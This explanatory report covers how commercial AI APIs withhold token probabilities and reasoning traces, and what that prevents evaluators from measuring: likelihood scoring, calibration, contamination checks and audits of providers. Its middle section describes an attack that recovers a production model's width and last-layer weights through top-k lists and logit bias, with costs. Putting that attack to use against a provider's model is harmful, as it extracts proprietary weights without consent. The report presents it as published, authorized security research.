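# Withheld token probabilities and hidden reasoning in commercial AI APIs: what they stop evaluators from measuring

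## What a language model computes and what an API returns

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of every possible next piece. Chatbots and coding assistants repeat this calculation, adding a little text each time. Most people who use the strongest models send requests over the internet to the company that owns the model, through an application programming interface (API), rather than running the model on their own machines. The company decides what its servers send back. The response always includes the text of the answer, but it often omits the probabilities the model computed and the reasoning that many newer models write out before they answer.

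Most customers need only the model's answer. Evaluators, meaning the researchers, auditors and government institutes that test models from outside, often also need its token probabilities or reasoning, because several of their standard measurements use them as input. If the provider withholds these, the evaluator has to find a substitute or drop the measurement.

How much an evaluator can see depends first on who runs the model. Customers can use a closed model only through its provider's service, an arrangement that *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) attributes to the protection of trade secrets. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the billions of numbers set during training, and a person who runs the model on their own hardware can read every number it computes. An evaluator who rents the same model through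 another company's API sees only what that company chooses to send.

### From text to tokens

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers usually build the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, with byte-pair encoding. This procedure finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text, makes that pair a new symbol, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a small example with the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", so it becomes a new symbol, d, and the string becomes "dcddc". The most common pair is now "dc", which becomes e, and the string becomes "ede". The two merges shorten the string from eight symbols to three and increase the vocabulary from three entries to five.

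The same procedure, run on text from the internet, expands a starting alphabet of around a hundred characters into a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Most common words end up as a single token, and rare ones are split into several. Finlayson and colleagues put the vocabulary of OpenAI's models at more than 100,000 tokens.

### Logits, probabilities and the choice of a token

Suppose the request is the unfinished sentence "The train leaves at". The software cuts it into tokens and feeds them to the neural network, which produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one means a likelier token. To get from logits to probabilities the software applies a function called the softmax. If z_i is the logit of token i and the vocabulary has V tokens, the probability of token i is

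p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_V))

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The three exponentials add up to 11.107, and each token gets its share of that:

| Token | Logit | e^(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "noon" | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.41 |
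| "six" | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.41 |
| "dawn" | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.41 |

The last column gives the natural logarithm of each probability, called the log-probability or "logprob", which is what APIs usually report. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and anything less likely has a negative logprob. An even chance is −0.69, and one in a hundred is −4.6. The logprobs in the table are exactly 1 apart, as the logits are, because each logprob is the logit minus the same amount, the logarithm of 11.107. That amount depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary, so nobody can compute a logprob from a single logit.

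A setting called temperature controls how concentrated the probabilities are on the most likely tokens. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016; at 2, they become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1; always choosing the top token is called greedy decoding. Some APIs also let the customer add a number to chosen logits before a token is drawn. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the company's chat API, gives a range of −100 to 100 for this "logit bias"; a value of −100 should ban a token, and 100 should force its selection.

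Then the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it draws "noon" about two times in three. The software appends the token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text and computes new logits for the whole vocabulary. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the reply or the reply reaches a length limit. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

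The text contains only the token sampled at each step. A reply of "noon" looks the same whether the model gave that token a probability of 0.999, 0.665, or much less.

### The probability of a whole text

Because the model gives each token a probability in light of all the tokens before it, the probability of an entire text is the product of these figures. Say a text has three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.665, the second 0.245 and the third 0.090, each in its own context. The product is about 0.015. Products like this shrink very fast. A text of 500 tokens with an even chance at each step has a probability of about 3 × 10^−151, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers computers commonly use. Adding logarithms avoids the trouble, and gives the sequence log-likelihood:

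log p(x_1, …, x_n) = log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1) + … + log p(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1))

The bar means "given". For the three-token text, the sum is −0.41 − 1.41 − 2.41, or about −4.22 using unrounded values. For the 500-token text, it is a manageable −347. An evaluator can also sum over only the last part of a text. For instance, summing over just the tokens of an answer gives the log-likelihood of the answer given the question before it.

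### What an API can return about probabilities

The most complete output a provider could send is the full distribution, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the reply. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a reply of 500, that is 50 million numbers. Finlayson and colleagues think most APIs probably don't send it because of its size and expense, and possibly also because providers fear misuse.

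APIs that return any token probabilities usually return a top-k list, which holds the logprobs of only the k likeliest tokens at each position. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives an example in which a model sorts headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, with k set to 2, the API returned "Art" at 97.23% and "Sports" at 1.39%. The other 1.38% belongs to tokens outside the list, and the customer cannot tell how it is divided among them. For a headline about a smartphone, both entries were "Technology", one at practically 100% and the other at practically zero. These are different tokens that look alike in print, presumably because one of them begins with a space. The probability of a single word can therefore be split across several tokens, some of which may be left off the list.

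The logprob of the sampled token, the one that appears in the reply, is a separate item from the list of top k logprobs. At higher temperatures, the sampled token is sometimes outside the top k. OpenAI's older interface, documented in *Create completion*, always adds the sampled token to the list, so a request for five logprobs can return six.

Prompt log-probabilities cover the text that the customer supplies rather than the text that the model generates. OpenAI's older API returned them through a setting called echo. Anyone running an open-weight model can get both kinds. vLLM, a free program for running models on one's own machines, has one setting for the log-probabilities of generated tokens and another for those of the prompt, and setting either to −1 returns values for the entire vocabulary. According to a reply in *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*,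 a thread on vLLM's forum, the program computes log-probabilities before it applies the temperature, so the reported figure can differ from the probability used to sample the token.

To measure the probability a model assigns to a specific text, such as a wrong answer to an exam question or a paragraph from a published test, an evaluator needs logprobs for the prompt tokens. If the model generates freely, it will almost certainly produce a different text, and the API will report logprobs for that output instead. Telling the model to repeat the specified text does not help, because the logprobs would then show how reliably it copies.

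An evaluator can still score a text slowly, one token at a time, by sending the text so far, requesting a single token, and looking up the real next token in the top-k list. This works only if every token of the text appears in its list. *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, from the AI chip maker FuriosaAI, shows the output for a short prompt in which the token "system" has a logprob of −11.96, or a probability of about 6 in a million, and ranks 8,063rd at its position. The reference page for OpenAI's chat API allows lists of up to 20. One missing token leaves the text's total logprob unknown, and the missing tokens are the improbable ones, which affect the total most. The method also requires an API that lets the customer write the beginning of the model's reply and have the model continue it, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, no longer allows on its newer models.

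Prompt log-probabilities avoid this problem. The model has to process the prompt anyway, and a single pass can yield a distribution over the next token at every position, without generating any text. At each position, the software looks up the token that actually comes next and reports its logprob, whatever its rank. The evaluator then adds up these logprobs. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, a guide to the company's software for running models, lists scoring a prompt's likelihood as a use for prompt-token logits.

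### Reasoning traces

Most leading models are now reasoning models. They generate tokens like any other language model, but they write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before the answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude uses the trace to restate the problem, try approaches, abandon those that fail and check intermediate results. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives the trace's length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

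The trace changes what the probabilities of the answer mean. By the time the model writes its answer, the trace is part of the text before it. If a trace ends with the words "so the result is 21", the token "21" will follow with a probability close to 1. That holds even if half the traces the model could have written for the same question would have ended in some other number. The probability of an answer a to a question q is an average over all possible traces r:

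p(a | q) = Σ_r p(r | q) × p(a | q, r)

Nobody can list all the traces, so in practice the only way to estimate this sum is to ask the model the question many times and count how often each answer appears. If an API returns logprobs for the visible answer, they give the last factor for one trace.

An API can treat the trace in four ways. The simplest is to return the full text. *Thinking Mode*, an API guide from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a trace returned in a field beside the answer. In the guide's example, a user asks about the next day's weather in Hangzhou. The customer can read the reasoning that the date is needed first, and then see the model call a tool to get it.

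Other providers return a reasoning summary, a shorter text in place of the trace. At Anthropic, a different model from the one the customer is paying for writes the summary. In the company's example, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary gives three lines of division and the result, 21. A summary that seems complete can still omit parts of the trace, and a reader who has only the summary cannot check whether it does.

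An encrypted reasoning block is a copy of the trace that the customer holds but cannot read. A model that pauses to use a tool, such as a search engine, needs its earlier reasoning when it resumes, and the provider may not have stored it. So the server sends the customer the encrypted block, the customer returns it unchanged with the next request, and the server decrypts it. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes such a block on every reasoning step, whether or not a summary comes with it.

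The most limited form of disclosure is a count of reasoning tokens. OpenAI's guide shows a response with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens. The customer sees the other 162 but pays for all 1,186. A single response may also include a summary, an encrypted block and a count, but none of the original trace.

### Which measurement needs which output

Five kinds of measurement depend on outputs that go beyond the text of the answer:

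| Measurement | What the evaluator wants to know | Output it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring | Which option of a multiple-choice question is most probable under the model | Prompt log-probabilities for the tokens of every option |
| Calibration | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right | Probabilities of the candidate answers, from the full distribution or from a top-k list long enough to include them all; for a reasoning model, also an average over many traces |
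| Contamination detection | Whether the model's training data included the test questions | Prompt log-probabilities for the text of the test; for some methods, the full distribution at each position |
| Inspection of reasoning | How the model arrived at its answer | The full text of the reasoning trace |
| Checks on the served model and the bill | Whether the provider ran the model it advertised and counted the tokens correctly | Log-probabilities to compare with those of a known copy of the model; the full trace, for a recount of the tokens |

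## How access to token probabilities narrowed, and why

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers in 2020 through an API that could return log-probabilities for the text the model wrote and, with the echo parameter, for any text the customer supplied. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns neither. Google offered log-probabilities on its Gemini models for a time and then stopped. Anthropic has never offered them on Claude. This order of events counts against some of the explanations outsiders have proposed.

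### From completions to chat

GPT-3's interface, the completions API, took the beginning of a text and continued it. A customer who turned on the echo option could get token probabilities for a fixed passage in one request, without generating any new text.

OpenAI's chat API, launched in March 2023, took a list of messages and returned a reply without probabilities. It was the only way to reach the chat versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and developers soon complained. In *Is logprobs being deprecated*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer wanted to generate several texts under one prompt and rank them by how likely they were under another. The chat API could only draw new samples, whereas statistical software, as a second developer pointed out, usually also has a function to evaluate existing ones.

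The second function then became scarcer on the old API too. In October 2023 OpenAI stopped letting users combine echo with log-probabilities on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model it had released for the completions API only weeks before. Only the base models, which had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, kept the feature. Evaluators could therefore still score fixed texts on these models, but not on the instruction-following models that most customers used.

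OpenAI added two settings to its chat API on 15 December 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). One turns on log-probabilities, and the other sets the length of the top-k list. Both apply to generated tokens, and OpenAI did not restore echo. If a model answered a multiple-choice question with a single letter, an evaluator could now read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Scoring the full wording of the four options still required prompt log-probabilities, which the chat API did not provide.

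### Reasoning models

Log-probabilities disappeared again in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A contributor to another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, noted that no reasoning model had returned them since, including GPT-5. The developer who started the thread had been using them to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents, and had to remove the setting after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Non-reasoning models generally kept the feature, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, returned lists of up to 20 tokens. One exception was gpt-5-chat, a non-reasoning variant of GPT-5, which returned no log-probabilities, according to the same contributor.

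Log-probabilities became available again with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, but only when reasoning was turned off. OpenAI's reasoning models have a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how many reasoning tokens the model generates before its answer, and GPT-5.1 added the value "none". OpenAI had not listed the return of log-probabilities among the new features, and users discovered it by testing.

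A month later, OpenAI documented the rule in *Using GPT-5.2*. GPT-5.2 accepts the settings for log-probabilities, temperature, and top_p (which excludes the least likely tokens before sampling) only when reasoning effort is "none". At any other effort, or on the original GPT-5 models, a request that includes them raises an error. This affected customers little at first, since "none" was the default on both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI changed the default to "medium" with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

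### The record by model

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compiled the record for three companies:

| Model | Release | Log-probabilities returned? | Longest top-k list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Depends on configuration | 5 |
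| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Depends on configuration | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | – |
| All Claude models | – | No | – |

The figure of 5 for the newer GPT models conflicts with OpenAI's own reference page, which gives a limit of 20. Users' tests suggest that the real limit varied by model and over time. In a third forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user found that GPT-5.1 accepted requests for up to five entries, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned only one and failed when asked for more. Another user later got 20 entries from GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 mini still failed at that length. The failures produced generic server errors rather than the API's missing-permission message, so they look more like faults than policy. OpenAI also warns that support for individual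 settings differs by model, so an evaluator has to test each model.

Hsiao dates Google's withdrawal of log-probabilities to Gemini 3.1 Pro in one place and to 3.0 Pro in another. The earlier date fits better with a reply on Google's developer forum. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that the feature worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the two newer models, through either of Google's two APIs, and asked whether this was a bug or a decision. Someone, apparently from Google's staff, replied that the behaviour was "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities. The reply did not cover later generations.

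OpenAI has released many models since GPT-5.4. For most of them, an evaluator has to infer the position from two rules. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the company tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". It also lists which models accept "none" at all. OpenAI adds in its guide to reasoning models that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject that value. Put together, the rules give this:

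| Model | Release | Accepts effort "none"? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned in the model guide |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No | No, stated outright |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | Yes | Implied when reasoning is off |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | No | No, by the rule for the family |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 2026 | Yes | Implied when reasoning is off |
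| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | No | Presumably no, if the same rule holds |

The first row is the least certain, because OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* lists "none" as an accepted reasoning effort but doesn't mention log-probabilities. The pattern in the other rows is fairly clear. The most capable models return no log-probabilities, and an evaluator who wants them from the GPT-6 generation has to choose a cheaper model and turn its reasoning off. Customers who leave GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Terra on the default setting get "medium" effort, so a measurement made with log-probabilities describes a configuration that many of them never use.

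Missing log-probabilities already limit what researchers can compare. Hsiao asked whether log-probabilities or a model's stated confidence gives a better score when one model grades another's text. The study covered 18 models from three families, but it could compare the two methods only within the GPT family, the one family that still returned log-probabilities across several releases.

### What the last layer gives away

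The best documented technical reason for restricting these outputs comes from linear algebra. By the time a language model is ready to compute logits, it has condensed the whole prompt into a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. The number h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The model multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed matrix of weights, W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary and h columns:

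z = W × g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden vector and z is the list of logits. The vocabulary is much larger than h, the width of the hidden vector. Meta's first LLaMA models had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Even the widest model computed its 32,000 logits from only 8,192 numbers, so the logits could not all vary independently.

For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A hidden vector (a, b) then gives the logits a, b, a + b and 2a − b. One prompt might produce 3, 1, 4 and 5, and another −1, 2, 1 and −4. Whatever the prompt, the third logit is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. Someone who sees enough outputs will notice that the first two logits always determine the other two, and can conclude that the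 width is 2 without seeing the hidden vector or W.

The general version uses the rank of a matrix, which is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the rest. If the logits from n different prompts are the columns of a matrix Q, then Q = W × H, where H holds the n hidden vectors. Because H has only h rows, the rank of Q cannot exceed h. It grows with each new prompt until it reaches that limit. Log-probabilities work nearly as well as logits. Each is the logit minus an amount that, for a given prompt, is the same for every token, so using them raises the rank by at most one.

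Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this into an attack on commercial APIs. They first tried it on six models whose widths were public. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the number of independent directions rose with the number of prompts until it reached 2,048, then stayed there. For five of the six models, the estimate was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768, which they attributed to the model in effect using only 757 of its dimensions.

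An outsider can also use the same outputs to recover W, but only up to a reversible scrambling of the h hidden numbers. Scrambling those numbers and changing W to match leaves every output the same, so an outsider can't tell which version the model uses. On the six public models, the reconstructed matrices were tens to hundreds of times closer to the true weights than random ones were.

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned a full set of logits. They got around this by combining two ordinary features, the top-k list and logit bias. A large enough bias lifts an unlikely token into the list, where its log-probability is visible. Because the customer chose the size of the bias, they can calculate the original value.

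Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and confirmed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They recovered only the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for under $200, and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI had approved the extraction beforehand and helped check the results, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

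The last layer is a small part of a model. In a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, W has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total and not enough to run the model. But companies had been keeping even basic facts about their models secret. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size in its technical report, citing competition and safety. A model's width often correlates with its total size. Carlini and colleagues were also concerned that later attacks might extend theirs and recover more.

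### The leak as a check on providers

Finlayson and colleagues published a study in March 2024, within days of Carlini's group. They used the same property to estimate GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096, but drew a different conclusion from it.

A model's possible logits fill only an h-dimensional slice of a much larger space, and the position of that slice depends on W. Two models with separately trained last layers have different slices, so a customer can record a model's slice as a signature and test later outputs against it. If the probabilities for a fixed prompt change but the signature stays the same, the provider has left the last layer alone and changed something else, perhaps a hidden instruction placed before the customer's text. If the signature changes as well, the provider has altered the last layer or replaced the model. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak is therefore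 a feature as much as a flaw, because it lets customers hold a provider to account for unannounced changes.

The two groups agree on the facts but disagree about whether the outputs are more useful to honest customers than to people trying to steal the model. Based on what either group demonstrated, Finlayson and colleagues have a good case that honest customers benefit more. The provider reveals its model's width and a fraction of a percent of its weights, and the public can check at any time what it is paying for. The case weakens if someone finds a way to use the last layer to recover the ones before it. Carlini and colleagues had no such method, and they noted that earlier techniques for extracting whole networks do not scale to production language models.

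Model owners sometimes want this kind of access themselves. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a hidden mark that a developer can train into a model to recognise stolen copies. The developer checks a suspicious service by examining the top-k log-probabilities it returns. Lu and colleagues consider such remote checks infeasible if the service returns only text.

### Why probabilities make copying cheaper

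A competitor can also copy a model's behaviour without learning any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. OpenAI has sold this as a service since October 2024, when it launched a platform for training its cheaper models on the outputs of its larger ones. Distillation works with text alone, but probabilities give the student more information per token.

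Suppose the teacher is the three-word model from the earlier example, which continues "The train leaves at" with "noon" (0.665), "six" (0.245) or "dawn" (0.090). The student knows nothing yet and gives each word a probability of one third. In standard training, each step moves the student's logits in proportion to the gap between a target and the student's current probabilities. A developer who has the teacher's probabilities can use them as the target. A developer who has only sampled text must use the word that the teacher happened to draw, and treat its probability as 1. The gaps come out as follows:

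| What the student learns from | "noon" | "six" | "dawn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's probabilities | +0.332 | −0.088 | −0.243 |
| A sampled "noon" | +0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| A sampled "six" | −0.333 | +0.667 | −0.333 |
| A sampled "dawn" | −0.333 | −0.333 | +0.667 |

With the probabilities, the student learns in a single step that "six" is a reasonable alternative and "dawn" a poor one. A sampled "noon" pushes both down equally, and about one time in eleven the sample is "dawn", which moves the student in the wrong direction. Over many draws, the average of the sampled rows, weighted by how often each word comes up, approaches the top row. Both developers are therefore training toward the same target, but the one with only text has to average out the noise. Estimating the 0.245 with a standard error s of 0.01, or one percentage point, takes roughly 1,850 draws by the formula p(1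 − p)/s². A top-k list with three entries gives the figure in one request.

In practice the advantage is smaller than that, because developers train on millions of different positions rather than sampling the same one thousands of times, and much of the noise cancels out across them. The student also needs the teacher's vocabulary, or a way to translate between the two vocabularies, before it can use the probabilities directly. With a reasoning model, much of what a competitor would want to copy is in the reasoning trace, which providers protect separately. Withholding probabilities makes distillation more expensive but does not prevent it.

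### What providers have said, and what others infer

Providers have explained very little of this. Only the 2024 changes have a well-documented motive. Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google altered their APIs in response to the attack. OpenAI has not published reasons for its later restrictions. It tells customers of GPT-5 models through its API that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", and its guides for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 state the condition on reasoning effort without explaining it. The reply on Google's forum confirmed that the withdrawal was deliberate but gave no reason.

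The dates make the attack on the last layer an unlikely explanation for the later withdrawals. The attack became public in March 2024, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all appeared later in Hsiao's record and all returned lists of 20. A list of 20 is also of little use for the attack on its own, since measuring a model's width h requires the logits of more than h tokens, which means over a thousand even for ada. Removing log-probabilities would not have been a complete defence either, because Carlini and colleagues also studied a version of the attack for APIs that offer logit bias but no log-probabilities.

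OpenAI's own condition suggests that reasoning is the cause, though two models complicate that explanation. Log-probabilities for the visible answer mean little after a long hidden trace, and they might reveal something about the trace that the company wants to keep private. Either would be a sensible reason to withhold them. But gpt-5-chat does not reason, and it still returned none. Google also managed to return them from a reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

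OpenAI may restrict log-probabilities partly for engineering reasons. It withdraws temperature and top_p under the same condition, and neither reveals anything secret. Both affect how the software draws tokens, so the company may simply prefer to fix the whole sampling procedure when a model reasons. The contributor who wrote about gpt-5-chat claimed, without giving evidence, that OpenAI had been running a separate softmax calculation just to produce presentable log-probabilities, with special tokens hidden, and had probably decided to abandon it. The server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are consistent with a feature that gets little maintenance, but also with many other explanations.

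Preventing distillation is a plausible motive for withholding probabilities from the strongest models, which competitors would most want to copy. The GPT-6 family follows that pattern, but so would any family whose strongest models cannot turn their reasoning off, so the pattern does not show whether distillation or reasoning is the cause. The distillation motive also does not explain why OpenAI returned 20 log-probabilities per token from GPT-4o, then a flagship model.

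The end of echo came before both the attack paper and the first reasoning model, so it needs a separate explanation. Customers guessed at the time that OpenAI wanted to stop outsiders from feeding in copyrighted passages to see how familiar they were to the model, or from scoring the same text every day to detect a decline in quality. OpenAI did not confirm either guess, but echo did make both tests easy, and log-probabilities for generated tokens are a poor replacement for it in both.

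## Scoring multiple-choice answers by likelihood

In likelihood scoring, an evaluator determines a model's answer to a multiple-choice question from the probabilities it gives the options, so the model does not have to write anything. *Look at the Text* (2024) recounts that researchers ranked the options' log-probabilities for early models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions too poorly for anyone to reliably identify a choice in their replies. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher-level mathematics, still uses the method because an option gets the same score on every run and no software has to find the answer in a paragraph of prose.

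### The procedure

NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* sets out the steps:

1. The evaluator joins the question and one option into a single text and sends it to the model with echo turned on.
2. The API returns a log-probability for every token of that text.
3. The evaluator's software cuts the same text into tokens, finds where the question ends and the option begins, and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens.
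4. The evaluator does the same for the other options. The one with the highest sum counts as the model's answer.

The third step needs a copy of the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the software puts the boundary one token too early or too late, every sum is wrong.

Even a correct sum has a bias. Each extra token adds another negative number, so long options tend to lose to short ones. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, from the non-profit laboratory behind the widely used testing program lm-evaluation-harness, lists the usual remedies. For an option a with n tokens and L characters, after a question q, the scores are:

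- raw: log p(a | q)
- per token: log p(a | q) / n
- per character: log p(a | q) / L
- relative to the option alone: log p(a | q) − log p(a)

EleutherAI counts bytes rather than characters, but the two counts are the same for plain English text. The last score measures how much the question raises the option's probability. It takes an extra request because the model must also score the option without the question.

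Suppose option A has two tokens, with log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.2, and option B has four, with log-probabilities of −0.7, −0.6, −0.8 and −0.7. A is 16 characters long and B is 18. Without the question, the model gives A a log-probability of −7.0 and B −9.5.

| Score | Option A | Option B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −2.2 | −2.8 | A |
| Per token | −1.1 | −0.7 | B |
| Per character | −0.138 | −0.156 | A |
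| Relative to the option alone | 4.8 | 6.7 | B |

Two of the scores pick A and two pick B, even though the model's probabilities are the same in every row. The per-character score would also pick B if B were more than about 1.27 times (2.8/2.2) as long as A.

GPT-3's developers used the per-token score for most tasks and the relative score for three, justifying the relative score only by its better results. EleutherAI's harness reports the raw and per-byte scores. It omits the per-token score because two models could assign the same probability as each other to every text and still get different per-token scores if they split the text into different tokens.

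None of these corrections works in every case. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often overcorrects and favours long answers. Oostermeijer's alternative computes each option's probability from an explicit assumption about typical answer length, which reduced the bias without extra requests. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text, and found that both length normalization and the relative score helped when the correct option was the shorter one and hurt when it was the longer one. This is the reverse of what the arithmetic above suggests, and the average gain was small or negative. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by using options that all have the same number of tokens, such as "16-bit", which works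 for a purpose-built test but not for an existing benchmark.

### What a chat-only API rules out

All four scores depend on prompt log-probabilities. lm-evaluation-harness' *API Model Backend* states that likelihood and multiple-choice tasks run only on completions endpoints, not on chat endpoints. The obstacle is that chat endpoints have no way to score text that the customer supplies. The chat format itself doesn't prevent scoring, since the harness can wrap a question in a model's chat format and send it to a completions endpoint.

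Some of the best-known tests of language models cannot run in their original harness form on a closed model that offers only chat. They include HellaSwag, which asks for the most logical ending to a short story; PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense; and ARC, which consists of science exam questions. NVIDIA's *lm-evaluation-harness*, a catalogue of the tasks in the company's version of the harness, lists a chat variant of ARC and several of MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. It lists none for HellaSwag, PIQA or WinoGrande, a test in which the model fills a blank with one of two options.

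An evaluator could still list the endings of a HellaSwag story as options A to D and ask the model for a letter. But the model would then compare all four endings in one prompt, whereas the original test scores each ending separately as a continuation of the story, without showing the model the others.

The restrictions on closed models have also changed how evaluators test open ones. HELM, Stanford's evaluation project, had offered a method that took answers from token probabilities. For its MMLU leaderboard, it had every model write the letter of its answer instead, because Anthropic's API for Claude 3 and many other recent APIs returned no probabilities (Mai and Liang, 2024, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*). Claude 3 still needed a different prompt, because it replied in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with only a single letter.

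### Reading the first token

If an API returns the top-k log-probabilities for each generated token, an evaluator can still use part of this method. The evaluator shows lettered options, asks for a letter, and compares the letters' log-probabilities at the first position of the reply. One request covers all the options, and their lengths no longer matter.

The letters are essential for telling the options apart by their first token. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* quotes an MMLU question on how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's reputation. All four options begin with "It", so without letters their first tokens would be identical.

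When an API returns only the most likely tokens, an answer option outside that list has no score. Suppose the API returns five entries: "A" at 0.62, "The" at 0.21, "C" at 0.09, "B" at 0.03 and "Based" at 0.02. The probability of "D" cannot exceed 0.02, or it would have displaced "Based", but it could be a millionth. This doesn't affect accuracy, because "A" is the most likely option either way, but it does matter to an evaluator who needs the probability of "D" itself. If all five entries are openings such as "The" or "Sure", the evaluator cannot tell which option is most likely.

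Prefilling, or writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue, used to solve the last problem. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping preambles and enforcing formats. If the evaluator prefills "The correct option is (", the next token is almost certain to be a letter. Claude's API never returned a probability for that letter, but the evaluator knew exactly where the answer began and could repeat the request to see how often each letter came up.

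According to Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later models return an error if a request includes a prefilled reply, whether or not reasoning is on. Several of the newest, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, also reject requests that force the model to start with a tool call, which could have served the same purpose. Customers can still require a structured format, so evaluators can easily extract the final letter. But customers cannot switch off reasoning on those two models, and evaluators have no dependable way to get the answer the models would give without it.

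### When the two methods disagree

Generative scoring works on any API, so the practical question is how far its results differ from those of likelihood scoring. Hugging Face ran into this when Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on its public leaderboard than in Meta's own paper, on what was supposedly the same MMLU test. The company found three implementations in use. MMLU's creators compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored every other token. HELM had the model generate a token and checked whether it was the right letter. EleutherAI's harness compared the likelihoods of the full answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it. Hugging Face ran all three on eight open models, including these:

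| Model | Four letters compared | Letter generated | Full answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

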